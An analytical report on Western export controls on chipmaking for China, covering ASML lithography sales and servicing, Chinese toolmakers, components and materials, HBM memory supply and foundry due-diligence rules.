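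Other Chinese factories can still buy an older immersion model, the NXT:1980Di, which came out in 2015 and which the AI Futures Project treats as capable of making 7-nanometre chips. The current rules therefore depend heavily on who buys a machine and how they use it. *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, calls such sales a critical gap. The MATCH Act would ban all sales of immersion machines to China, along with servicing, and by 9 December 2026 Congress was close to voting on it despite Dutch objections.

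China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. It imported another 95 in 2025, according to TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026). More than 300 may now be running in Chinese factories, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 41 per cent in 2024 to 33 per cent in 2025, then to 19 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 and 14 per cent in the second. In October ASML expected China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales for the whole year (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). It forecast total sales of €44 billion to €45 billion (金融界, 2026, *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高，部分客户就2029至2030年设备采购表达意向*), so its Chinese sales would come to about €9 billion. Much of the fall in China's share reflects rapid growth in ASML's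 sales elsewhere.

The forecast also suggests that sales to China picked up in the second half of the year. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, warned in April that ASML planned to start shipping certain DUV machines there as soon as the autumn, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026).

### Why installed machines need their maker

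The 300 or so machines already in China need constant servicing. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes how ASML keeps full-time staff at its customers' factories to maintain and calibrate the machines and replace worn parts. One regular job is to change the laser that supplies the light. ASML also provides software updates. In the third quarter of 2026, it earned €3.3 billion worldwide from services and upgrades, 28 per cent of its sales.

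Outsiders who attempt this work without the right tools can seriously damage the machine. A Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times warned that removing one of the two moving stages that carry the wafers, without factory calibration, can destroy an alignment that field engineers cannot easily restore. In October, TrendForce (2025) relayed a report that Chinese engineers had damaged an ASML machine while taking it apart to copy it, and had to ask ASML for help. The report relies on unnamed sources, but the difficulty it describes is plausible.

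American toolmakers are not allowed to service advanced Chinese factories, but Dutch and Japanese firms still can, with some limits. ASML's former chief executive Peter Wennink has said the company can service most of its machines in China but cannot use American spare parts that fall under export controls.

Some experts believe that China's advanced machines would all be inoperable within a year if foreign engineers left, according to ChinaTalk. CNAS more cautiously expects that China would struggle to keep its lithography equipment running. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that the Dutch government planned to let some of ASML's servicing licences expire at the end of the year. SMIC might then lose its ability to make 7-nanometre chips within about a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China*. But ASML was still servicing advanced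 Chinese factories in 2026, so the prediction was not tested.

ChinaTalk gives good reasons to doubt that the factories would stop so soon. ASML hires engineers in China for most of this work, and they would still be there if the company left. Chinese factories also have some practice at managing without ASML. Tom's Hardware reported that they have bought second-hand wafer stages, optical parts and sensors and had independent engineers, including former lithography specialists, install them. Some of this work has improved older machines.

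Chinese factories would find a shortage of parts a bigger problem than a shortage of people. It is unclear whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could still send them lasers under the MATCH Act. A Chinese firm, Beijing RSLaser, has a prototype laser of the right wavelength, but designed it for 90- and 65-nanometre machines, which are generations behind. A factory could strip some of its machines for parts to keep the others running, but its output would shrink. Production of the most advanced chips would probably suffer first, because repeated patterning leaves the least room for error. A factory making 28-nanometre chips could tolerate much more wear on its machines.

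### Ending service or ending sales

Supporters of the MATCH Act expect a ban on servicing to do more than a ban on new machines. That depends on how many machines would fail without servicing. Suppose China has 300 machines and would otherwise import 95 more a year. If ASML stopped selling, China would have 24 per cent fewer machines after one year (300 instead of 395) and 39 per cent fewer after two. For a ban on servicing to do more harm, over about a quarter of the machines would have to fail in the first year and over about two-fifths by the end of the second.

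Ending service would have a far larger effect than ending sales if the machines became inoperable within a year, but a smaller one if Chinese engineers kept nine in ten of them running. Nobody outside ASML and its customers has the repair records needed to determine how long the machines would last without service.

The case for ending service is stronger when only AI chips are considered. SMIC already cannot buy new immersion machines from ASML, so a wider sales ban would have little further effect on it. Its advanced production relies on ASML machines it already owns, and maintaining them is one of the few services foreign suppliers still provide it.

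Ending service would also push China to build up its own repair industry. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese development of competing technology. CNAS replies to this kind of argument that sales and servicing already teach Chinese engineers how the machines work. ASML has an interest in keeping the business, but its warning could still be correct, because a Chinese factory that can call ASML has less reason to buy untried parts from a local supplier.

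### Chinese immersion machines

China has worked on lithography since at least 2002, when Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) was founded to build DUV machines. SMEE's best product is a 90-nanometre machine without immersion, and the company has sold very few. In 2023 it announced an immersion machine for 28-nanometre chips, but no factory has used it. In December 2025 SMEE won a government contract for a machine with a resolution of 110 nanometres and an overlay of 15 nanometres, six times coarser than ASML's best.

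A newer company, Yuliangsheng, has got further. The *Financial Times* reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing an immersion machine made by the company, which prints 28-nanometre-class features in one exposure. The newspaper compared the machine with one ASML released in 2008. With repeated patterning, it could in theory make 7- or even 5-nanometre chips.

On 27 July 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started manufacturing immersion machines and planned to make about five that year and roughly 20 in 2027. ASML's shares fell by more than 8 per cent. The next day Potkin (2026), writing for Reuters, named the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, which had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. The first machines were due to go to the foundries SMIC and Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT.

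The five machines that headlines called mass production are less than 4 per cent of the roughly 130 immersion machines ASML ships in a year. Potkin's source said the machine needed further testing and was far from matching ASML's. Neither Aishengna nor its customers have confirmed the reports, and nobody has published the machine's speed or overlay. Even if Aishengna makes 20 machines in 2027, they would replace only about a fifth of the 95 DUV machines China imported in 2025.

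The machines also contain foreign parts, including some critical components from Japan. In September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Yuliangsheng's machine used projection lenses from Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*). If the report is right, Yuliangsheng got the lenses indirectly, which would be hard to do reliably for dozens of machines. It isn't clear whether Aishengna's production models use the same lenses.

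One sign that these machines may do better than SMEE's did is that Huawei is now investing in the suppliers and getting their machines into factories, including SMIC's. Huawei is also testing Yuliangsheng's machine on its own production lines. A new machine improves only when engineers can run it on real wafers and fix what goes wrong, and Chinese factories had long avoided domestic lithography machines.

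### The EUV prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret project in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. The team, which included former ASML engineers, finished it in early 2025. The machine nearly filled a factory floor and produced EUV light, but had not made working chips. Beijing aimed to make chips on it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

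Some recruits worked under false names, and their knowledge of ASML's machines was essential, according to Reuters' sources. The team salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others through intermediaries. About 100 recent graduates took components apart and put them back together, with a camera over each desk. The project's main weakness was its optics, because the team could not obtain any comparable to Zeiss's.

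Generating light is an early step in developing an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. The machine must then print a pattern on a wafer, make working chips, and do so thousands of times a day without frequent breakdowns. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but its EUV machines did not produce commercial chips until 2019. Nikon and Canon also tried to develop EUV machines but never reached commercial production.

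By August 2026 the prototype had still not exposed a wafer, according to Tom's Hardware. The news that year was mostly about light sources. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology had reached about 100 watts of EUV light, while ASML's production machines use about 600. Another team, led by Lin Nan, a former head of light-source technology at ASML, was converting 3.42 per cent of its laser's energy into EUV light, while a commercial machine needs roughly 5.5 per cent.

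In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source that it said was 90 per cent Chinese-made. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reported that its output was 15 watts and that mass production was three to five years away. That output is a fortieth of the light in ASML's machines, so each exposure would take about 40 times as long if everything else were equal.

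The same month, Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing EUV, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026) reports that Fouquet dismissed Chinese lithography makers' progress as not significant. Both men have a stake in what they say. Experts interviewed in Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026) doubted that China could build a viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, suspected that the announcements were partly meant to persuade Western governments that their controls were pointless.

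### Forecasts of volume production

The AI Futures Project estimated when China will use its own machines for large-scale commercial production, based on how long the same progress took ASML and the wider industry. One method counts that time forward from when China began work on the technology, and the other counts from 2025, given the level China's machines had reached by then.

| Goal | Starting point in China | Years added | Forecast |
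|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV for 7 nm chips | SMEE's founding in 2002, or its first DUV machine of an earlier type in 2011 | 30 or 27 | 2032–2038 |
| Immersion DUV for 7 nm chips | Yuliangsheng's prototype in 2025 | 8 or 11 | 2033–2036 |
| EUV for 5 nm chips | Start of the EUV effort in 2015 or 2021 | 23 | 2038–2044 |
| EUV for 5 nm chips | Shenzhen prototype in 2025 | 12 or 14 | 2037–2039 |

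These dates are only a starting point, because they assume China will move at ASML's historical pace. China may well be faster, because it knows which approaches worked, it has ASML machines to take apart, and the state will pay for development that no private investor would. For example, a Chinese team can skip xenon, which ASML's engineers tried as the source of EUV light before they settled on tin. The AI Futures Project also expects AI to speed up some of the research, but it is very unsure by how much. On the other hand, ASML could draw on Zeiss, Trumpf and the world's best chipmakers, while Chinese firms have weaker suppliers and less experienced customers.

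Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about China's chances. In March 2026 he predicted that it would have fully domestic DUV machines and pre-commercial EUV machines by 2030. The two forecasts for EUV are closer than they look, since ASML's own EUV machines were arguably pre-commercial for 13 years, from 2006 to 2019, but the forecasts for DUV differ more. If Aishengna delivers 20 machines in 2027 and factories use them to make 7-nanometre chips at a reasonable cost, the mid-2030s forecast will look much too late.

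## Other chipmaking equipment, parts and materials

Every wafer that goes through a lithography machine also goes through machines that coat, etch, clean and inspect it. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan sell most of these other machines, so controls on them depend more on the US and Japanese governments than on the Dutch. Chinese firms have also made much more progress on them than on lithography. World sales of all types of chipmaking equipment were $136.2 billion in 2025, according to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*.

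### What each machine does

Deposition machines coat the wafer with films, some only a few atoms thick. In chemical vapour deposition, gases react on the wafer and leave a solid layer. In physical vapour deposition, the machine knocks atoms off a block of metal and they settle on the wafer. Atomic layer deposition is slower and more precise because the machine lets in one gas at a time, so each cycle adds no more than about one layer of atoms. According to CSET, American firms, led by Applied Materials and Lam, had 61 per cent of the whole deposition market in 2024, Japanese firms 15 per cent and Dutch firms 11 per cent.

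Etching machines remove material from the wafer. Wet etching uses liquid chemicals, which etch sideways as well as down. Dry etching uses plasma, an electrically charged gas. Its particles strike the wafer almost vertically and can cut much narrower trenches, so advanced chips rely more on dry etching. American firms had 59 per cent of the dry-etching market in 2024 and Japanese firms had 29 per cent, with Lam and Tokyo Electron the leading suppliers.

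Ion implanters fire charged atoms of elements such as boron into chosen parts of the silicon to change how well those parts conduct electricity. The American firms Applied Materials and Axcelis are the main suppliers. Inspection machines search for defects, often by comparing images of neighbouring chips that should be identical. Metrology machines measure line widths, film thickness and alignment. KLA sells more than half of the machines in these two groups.

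A coater-developer spins each wafer to spread photoresist evenly, bakes it, passes it to the attached lithography machine and washes away the unwanted resist after exposure. It has to keep pace with the lithography machine, and ASML's best immersion machines need a new wafer every 11 seconds. Tokyo Electron makes about nine-tenths of the world's coater-developers. Screen, another Japanese company, also makes them but is better known for its cleaning machines, a market it leads.

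### Which machines are hardest to replace

Chinese firms' sales are a rough guide to how hard each type of machine is to make. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026) gives their share of world sales by type of machine for 2025. The market-research firm Yole Group says Chinese suppliers lag in their home market most of all in lithography, then in inspection and metrology, ion implanters and resist processing. The machines below are ordered from hardest to easiest, based on this evidence and on how demanding each machine's job is. Lithography, where Chinese firms had 0.2 per cent of world sales, is left out.

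| Type of machine | Main foreign suppliers | Chinese position |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection and metrology | KLA, Applied Materials | Small share even at home |
| Coater-developers | Tokyo Electron, Screen | Small share even at home |
| Atomic layer deposition and the most demanding etching | ASM International, Tokyo Electron, Lam | Under 1% of world sales in atomic layer deposition (2024) |
| Ion implanters | Applied Materials, Axcelis | Small share at home, but up 2.8 points worldwide in 2025 |
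| Other deposition and dry etching | Applied Materials, Lam, Tokyo Electron | 9.8% of all deposition (2025), 11% of all dry etching (2024) |
| Cleaning and polishing | Screen, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials | 12.6% of polishing (2025) |

Cleaning machines are near the bottom because their performance is easy to judge. Engineers wash a wafer, check it with an inspection machine they already trust, and adjust the process if particles remain. Inspection machines are harder to judge because finding the flaws one missed requires a better one. An inspection machine must spot tiny flaws across a 300-millimetre wafer without holding up production, and its software must separate harmful flaws from harmless ones. KLA has spent decades improving its software at the world's leading factories. Poor inspection machines also slow work on every other Chinese machine, because engineers can't see the faults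 they need to fix.

Etching advanced NAND flash memory, the kind that stores files in phones and data centres, is difficult because the machine has to cut deep, very narrow holes through well over 100 layers of cells. If a hole bends on the way down, no later step can straighten it. China's largest NAND maker, YMTC, wants 70 per cent of its tools to be Chinese but still depends on foreign ones for advanced products, according to Li (2026), in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*.

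China especially needs precise etching and deposition because it lacks EUV machines and relies instead on repeated patterning, which adds many etching and coating steps. ASML told congressional investigators that its immersion machines could make 3- to 5-nanometre chips only in combination with advanced etching and deposition machines, and that the yield would probably be too low to make economic sense.

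### Chinese toolmakers at home

Chinese toolmakers raised their share of the home market from 6 per cent in 2020 to 14 per cent in 2023, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* (October 2025). In 2025, Chinese machines made up about 23 per cent of Chinese chipmakers' equipment spending, according to the Chinese research firm JW Insights, as reported by the Korean journalist 이 (2026) in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*. JW Insights put their share of machines installed at 35 per cent, up from 25 per cent in 2024.

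The newspaper describes the 35 per cent as a share of all the machines in Chinese factories, which is hard to believe. Even if half of all new machines had been Chinese, the total would have had to grow by two-thirds in one year to lift the share from 25 to 35 per cent. The figure more likely covers only machines installed during 2025. In that case, the average Chinese machine cost a little over half as much as the average foreign one, which fits the pattern of Chinese firms winning the simpler jobs first.

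No equally recent breakdown of spending by machine type is public, but Chinese toolmakers' shares of the world market allow an estimate. China accounts for about 37 per cent of the world equipment market, according to the Washington think tank Silverado (2026). If Chinese toolmakers sell almost everything at home, and China buys about 37 per cent of each type of machine, they receive roughly 34 per cent of Chinese spending on polishing machines, 28 per cent on etching and cleaning, and 26 per cent on deposition. The same calculation gives less than 1 per cent for lithography. The 18 per cent reported for domestic lithography equipment in 2025 is therefore probably a share of the number of machines, including cheap ones for packaging, and a poor guide to spending.

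Chinese officials have told chipmakers seeking approval for new capacity to show, through their procurement tenders, that at least half of the equipment will be Chinese, according to a Reuters report carried by GDN Online. Beijing has not published the rule, and Reuters relied on three unnamed people. Tom's Hardware's *China tells chipmakers to use homegrown chipmaking tools* adds that officials grant waivers to advanced factories. The rule therefore mainly affects factories for older chips, where Chinese machines are already good enough.

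China's purchases of domestic chipmaking equipment have not yet reduced its imports. Imports reached a record in 2025 because China's factories were expanding fast enough to buy more from both Chinese and foreign suppliers.

Hsiao (2026) found in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* that nine of ten listed toolmakers increased their revenue by between 13.9 and 49.1 per cent in the first half of 2026, but most did not improve their gross margins. Much of the two largest increases in profit came from items unrelated to equipment sales. An industry official says in Yicai Global's *China’s Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* (2026) that dozens of firms now make near-identical machines for each chipmaking step, and insiders expect mergers. Thin profits would normally limit research, but the state can pay for it.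 China's third national chip fund alone has about $48 billion, much of it meant for equipment.

### The House investigation of foreign sales

The House committee wanted to know how much equipment foreign companies were still selling to China, and to whom. Over 11 months it collected data from ASML, Applied Materials, KLA, Lam and Tokyo Electron, which together have 80 to 85 per cent of the world market. The data covered the financial years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025. The companies could comment on the findings before publication, and the committee did not accuse any of them of breaking the law.

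China spent $38 billion with the five companies in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022. This made up 39 per cent of their worldwide revenue. China's share was 44 per cent at Tokyo Electron and 36 per cent at both ASML and Applied Materials, according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). State-owned enterprises accounted for 69 per cent of the Chinese revenue. Some of the companies said part of the increase came from shipping older Chinese orders, using capacity freed up when customers elsewhere cut their spending in 2023.

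Much of this trade was legal because the rules target particular machines and buyers. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands bar sales to anyone in China of more than three dozen types of equipment used only for advanced chips. But many etching, deposition and cleaning machines work equally well for advanced and older chips, and these can be sold to any Chinese factory that is not on a restricted list. The committee also found that BIS had approved many sales to companies on its own list. Between 2021 and 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates. BIS approved 110 and refused 22, and the rest were returned or still pending. The approved machines were probably for older chips.

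The committee did not publish the companies' data, so outsiders cannot check its totals. The companies' financial years also end at different times, and Applied Materials defined restricted customers differently from the others. These problems could shift the figures somewhat, but not enough to change the main finding that China was a huge customer.

### When one country's firms take another's sales

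The investigation also produced some of the best available evidence of backfill. The committee compared sales to Chinese companies that were already on a US restricted list when they bought the equipment. Between 2022 and 2024, the three American toolmakers' sales to these companies fell by 56 per cent, to $786 million, while Tokyo Electron and ASML more than tripled theirs, to $1.23 billion and $2.98 billion respectively.

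BIS put YMTC on the Entity List in December 2022, and all five toolmakers counted it among their top 30 Chinese customers. Lam needs an American licence to supply YMTC with an ordinary etching machine. Tokyo Electron generally does not, because Washington exempts Japan and the Netherlands from its rules on foreign-made equipment, and those countries' own limits on buyers are looser.

The figures still overstate backfill. They imply that American sales fell by about $1 billion while ASML's and Tokyo Electron's combined sales rose by at least $2.8 billion, so most of the increase cannot have replaced lost American orders. ASML mainly sells lithography machines, which none of the three American companies makes, so the committee worried more about Tokyo Electron, which competes with them directly. Even Tokyo Electron's sales might have grown without the American restrictions, since Chinese factories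 were expanding and Washington kept adding its customers to the lists. The committee did not publish sales by customer and type of machine, which would show how much business the American companies lost to the other two.

American companies also found other Chinese buyers. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to companies already on a restricted list fell by about $900 million, but its sales to all companies that would be listed by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The committee suspects that new companies, some with ties to Huawei, were taking over the work of those already restricted. Aligning Japanese and Dutch rules with American ones would not have closed this gap, because the American rules had the same gap.

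The committee therefore recommended China-wide controls on every machine that can process 300-millimetre wafers, the size that all advanced factories use. It expects this to slow Chinese toolmakers, because they would have to replace every type of machine at once while their customers, the chip factories, struggled. CSIS, however, concludes from the record so far that the controls have mainly sped up the use of Chinese equipment. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* adds that broad American controls led Chinese buyers to design out American machines in particular. Both could be right about different policies, since the controls so far have left Chinese factories with enough foreign machines to keep running while they try out domestic ones, and nobody has tested the controls the committee recommends.

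### Parts inside the machines

Chinese toolmakers still import many of their components. An etching machine, for example, needs pumps to empty its chamber of air, valves to seal it, and a radio-frequency generator to turn gas into plasma. It also needs a matching network to make sure the power reaches the plasma, and an electrostatic chuck to hold the wafer still by electric charge. Leading suppliers include Switzerland's VAT for valves, Britain's Edwards and Japan's Ebara for pumps, and the American firms MKS and Advanced Energy for power supplies. Inspection machines also need fine optics and light sources, some of which come from Germany and Japan.

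One reason to control parts as well as machines is that Chinese toolmakers gain customers when foreign machines leave the market, and they can use foreign parts to serve those customers. Toolmakers often buy half or more of their components from other firms, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP, so losing those suppliers would leave Chinese toolmakers with many more components to develop. Components already seem to be a constraint. *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027* (Li, 2026) reports that slow deliveries of parts could delay the toolmakers' sales, though not whether the late parts are foreign.

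Congress has moved towards this view. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered in June 2026 by the Republican congressman Baumgartner (2026), contains a version of the MATCH Act that would require officials to assess whether electrostatic chucks, optics, lasers and certain power supplies are chokepoints. A part would qualify if China and the other countries of concern do not make a comparable one in high volume. Another clause goes further by putting Chinese toolmakers' plants in the same category as factories that make advanced chips. Suppliers would then need a licence to send those plants almost anything under American jurisdiction, including ordinary valves and pumps, and officials would normally refuse the licence.

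One objection is that such a rule would be hard to enforce, because makers of solar panels, displays and laboratory instruments also use vacuum pumps and valves. Distributors can resell these parts with little trace. Controls on parts would also need more countries to cooperate, including Switzerland and Britain, and any of them could weaken the restrictions by staying out.

A ban could also speed up Chinese development of parts, as earlier controls seem to have done with machines. The committee wanted BIS to ask industry which components are crucial. Controls make the most sense for a short list of parts that few firms can make, such as precision optics and the best power supplies. If ordinary pumps were banned, foreign suppliers would probably lose their sales and China would be delayed only a little.

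### Materials

Factories use up chemicals and wafers every day, so cutting off materials could hurt a factory that has all the machines it needs. Japanese firms are the strongest suppliers of these materials. JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm make most of the world's advanced photoresist, and Shin-Etsu and Sumco are the largest suppliers of wafers. Hoya and AGC make nearly all mask blanks for EUV, the coated plates on which mask makers draw circuit patterns. These blanks give Japan little leverage for now because China has no EUV machines in production.

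Photoresist is probably the strongest chokepoint among these materials. A factory adjusts its exposure, baking and etching to suit one formula, and switching to another can take many months of trials. The chemical also spoils, usually within about a year, so a factory cannot stockpile enough to last through a long cut-off. China is working on replacements, and Zhuhai Cornerstone, which is linked to the state-owned toolmaker SiCarrier, began producing chipmaking chemicals, including photoresist, in 2022. Wafers are easier to store, and Chinese companies already make them in the 300-millimetre size, though the best quality is still hard to match.

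The committee wants to control materials as well as machines and parts, including those for factories making chips up to 40 nanometres. These Chinese factories also make ordinary chips for cars and appliances around the world, so cutting off their materials could disrupt that supply. The committee acknowledged a similar danger in its plan for machines, and suggested letting foreign firms keep servicing existing factories for older chips that pose no major security risk. A ban on photoresist would need a comparable exemption, and officials would then have to make sure that exempt factories did not pass their supplies to SMIC.

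## Memory, contract manufacturing and design software

A Chinese factory with enough machines and photoresist can make processors, but AI chips also need design software and stacks of fast memory, and the best ones need a foreign foundry. South Korean firms lead in memory, Taiwan's TSMC leads in contract manufacturing, and three companies that do much of their work in the United States lead in design software.

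### Why AI processors need stacked memory

To produce each fragment of text, a processor running a language model has to read the model's parameters, the numbers set in training, from memory. Suppose these take up 70 gigabytes. Eight stacks of HBM3E, the type that earned most HBM revenue in mid-2026, supply about 9,600 gigabytes a second, so the processor can produce about 137 fragments a second. With ordinary server memory, which might supply 600 gigabytes a second, the same processor would produce fewer than nine fragments a second and spend most of its time waiting for data. Handling many users' requests together helps, because one reading of the parameters serves them all, but each user's text adds data that must also be read.

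HBM is fast because it has so many connections. A stack of HBM3E has 1,024 data lines, against 64 on an ordinary memory module, and each carries at least 9.2 gigabits a second:

$$
\frac{1{,}024\times 9.2}{8}\approx 1{,}180\text{ gigabytes a second}
$$

So many lines are practical only over a few millimetres, which is why the stack sits right beside the processor.

To build a stack, the manufacturer grinds each memory chip thin, etches holes through it and fills them with metal. It then bonds eight or more chips on top of one another, so that the filled holes, called through-silicon vias, carry signals between the chips. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, uses 3,000 vias in each of eight layers, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026).

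A fault in one layer can ruin the whole stack. If 70 per cent of eight-layer stacks work, each layer must succeed about 96 per cent of the time. At that rate, only 59 per cent of 12-layer stacks would work. Manufacturers build taller stacks to hold more data, so one that is slightly worse at bonding falls further behind with each generation.

### What the December 2024 controls cover

SK Hynix had 50 per cent of world HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 per cent and Micron 18 per cent, according to Counterpoint Research. An American ban that covered only Micron would therefore leave more than four-fifths of supply unrestricted.

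The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) deals with this by claiming jurisdiction over Korean stacks made with American technology. It covers memory with a "memory bandwidth density" (bandwidth divided by area) above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A stack of HBM3E measures about 11 by 11 millimetres and has a density close to 10. Every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit. BIS used density because buyers could have avoided a limit on bandwidth alone by using a larger number of smaller stacks.

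BIS normally refuses licences for Chinese companies but normally approves them for plants in China whose parent companies are based outside China and the other countries under a US arms embargo. American and allied chip designers can send stacks with a density below 3.3 to certain foreign-owned packaging plants in China without a licence, if they keep track of every stack.

Once an HBM stack is packaged with a processor, the rules for finished chips apply instead of the HBM limit. This makes sense for an Nvidia processor, which has its own limits, but it also created a loophole. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that Chinese buyers had obtained HBM attached to cheap logic chips and could then separate the two. The HBM limit still covers a stack attached to a chip that only controls it, so officials have to determine whether the chip does any serious processing.

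Chinese companies also had time to stockpile. SemiAnalysis estimated that they had acquired about 13 million stacks, most of them from Samsung and most before the controls began.

### How many processors the memory allows

The number of processors that a supply of memory allows is

$$
\text{processors}=\frac{\text{usable stacks}}{\text{stacks per processor}}\times\text{share that survive packaging}
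$$

Each Huawei Ascend 910C processor uses eight stacks, so one million stacks are enough for 125,000 processors, or about 94,000 if a quarter fail in packaging and their memory is lost with them. The 13 million stacks would be enough for 1.6 million processors before packaging losses.

China's future HBM supply depends on CXMT. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in August 2026 that the company was making HBM3E in small quantities. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported that by late October CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. Only 20 to 30 per cent of its output was usable, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix.

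The example below applies that difference to 10,000 wafers. It assumes that each wafer has room for 500 memory chips, each stack uses eight of them and no processors fail in packaging.

| Share of output that is usable | Stacks | Processors with eight stacks each |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (CXMT, low estimate) | 125,000 | 15,600 |
| 30% (CXMT, high estimate) | 187,500 | 23,400 |
| 70% (SK Hynix) | 437,500 | 54,700 |

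CXMT would need two to four times as many wafers as SK Hynix to supply the same number of processors. It could free up some of them by cutting its production of ordinary memory, where it already has 10 per cent of the world market by revenue. HardverFokusz.hu puts CXMT's yield at about 30 per cent in making the memory chips and 70 per cent in the later stages, or about 21 per cent overall. If those figures are right, CXMT loses far more output making the chips than stacking them, and the American limits on its equipment matter more than its inexperience with HBM.

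BIS tightened those equipment limits in January 2025 by widening its definition of advanced memory to cover factories that the earlier definition had left out. One new criterion is more than 3,000 vias per chip, almost exactly the number reported for CXMT's design.

One of Reuters' two unnamed sources said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 in tests and would cost more than foreign equivalents. Samsung was already selling the next generation, HBM4. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* suggests that CXMT could begin mass production in 2027.

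The best evidence of a shortage is that CXMT is going ahead despite such poor yields. Chinese buyers have also turned to unofficial channels, where HBM can cost several times more, and Huawei, Cambricon and two other designers raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50 per cent. Cambricon's latest sales fell short of expectations as its chip supply tightened, according to *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). Memory prices have risen outside China too, so the controls probably explain only part of the price increases.

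### TSMC and the chips that reached Huawei

TSMC can make AI processors with smaller features and fewer defects than any foundry in China can. It stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, when the United States extended its jurisdiction to chips made for Huawei with American technology. Other Chinese designers could still order from TSMC, but after October 2022 only if their chips stayed below the American performance limits.

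In October 2024 TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B processor and found a chip made by TSMC inside. TSMC informed the US government and stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese designer that had ordered a matching chip. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. In November, on American orders, TSMC stopped making AI chips at 7 nanometres and below for Chinese customers. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025, and Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own control list that June.

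CSIS reported in March 2025, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than two million of these chips before anyone noticed, and that Huawei had them all. Each Ascend 910C contains two, so Huawei could assemble about a million processors, or 750,000 if a quarter failed in packaging, as CSIS was also told. A million processors need eight million memory stacks, well below the 13 million that SemiAnalysis believed Chinese companies had acquired. Memory was therefore not yet the main constraint on Huawei, and some of the remaining stacks could be used with chips made by SMIC.

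The episode exposed a weakness in controls based on performance. It can be hard for a foundry to tell from a customer's design file how fast the finished product will be, and contracts may stop the foundry from examining the design closely. A customer can order chips that look harmless and have another company package several of them into a processor that exceeds the limits. BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of products with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but later concluded that smaller chips could exceed the limits too.

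### Due diligence by foundries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) shifted the burden of proof. A foundry must presume that any logic chip made at 16/14 nanometres or below is a restricted AI chip, unless one of these conditions holds:

- BIS has approved the designer, or the designer is based in Taiwan or one of a list of mostly allied countries and lets the foundry report its orders to BIS.
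- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other restricted countries, and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company approved by BIS confirms the same.

For products without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. Foundries estimate a chip's transistor count by multiplying its area by the transistor density the process allows. TSMC's 7-nanometre process fits about 91 million transistors into a square millimetre, so a chip reaches 30 billion at roughly 330 square millimetres. The main chip in a large AI processor is often twice that size.

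This test is much harder to cheat than a customer's own description, because the foundry knows the node and area of every chip it makes. But it still allowed small chips, which a buyer could order through a company outside China and combine later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows that gap. Designers based in China, Russia and other countries of concern, or owned by companies there, can no longer rely on a transistor count. Designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil can't either, according to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*.

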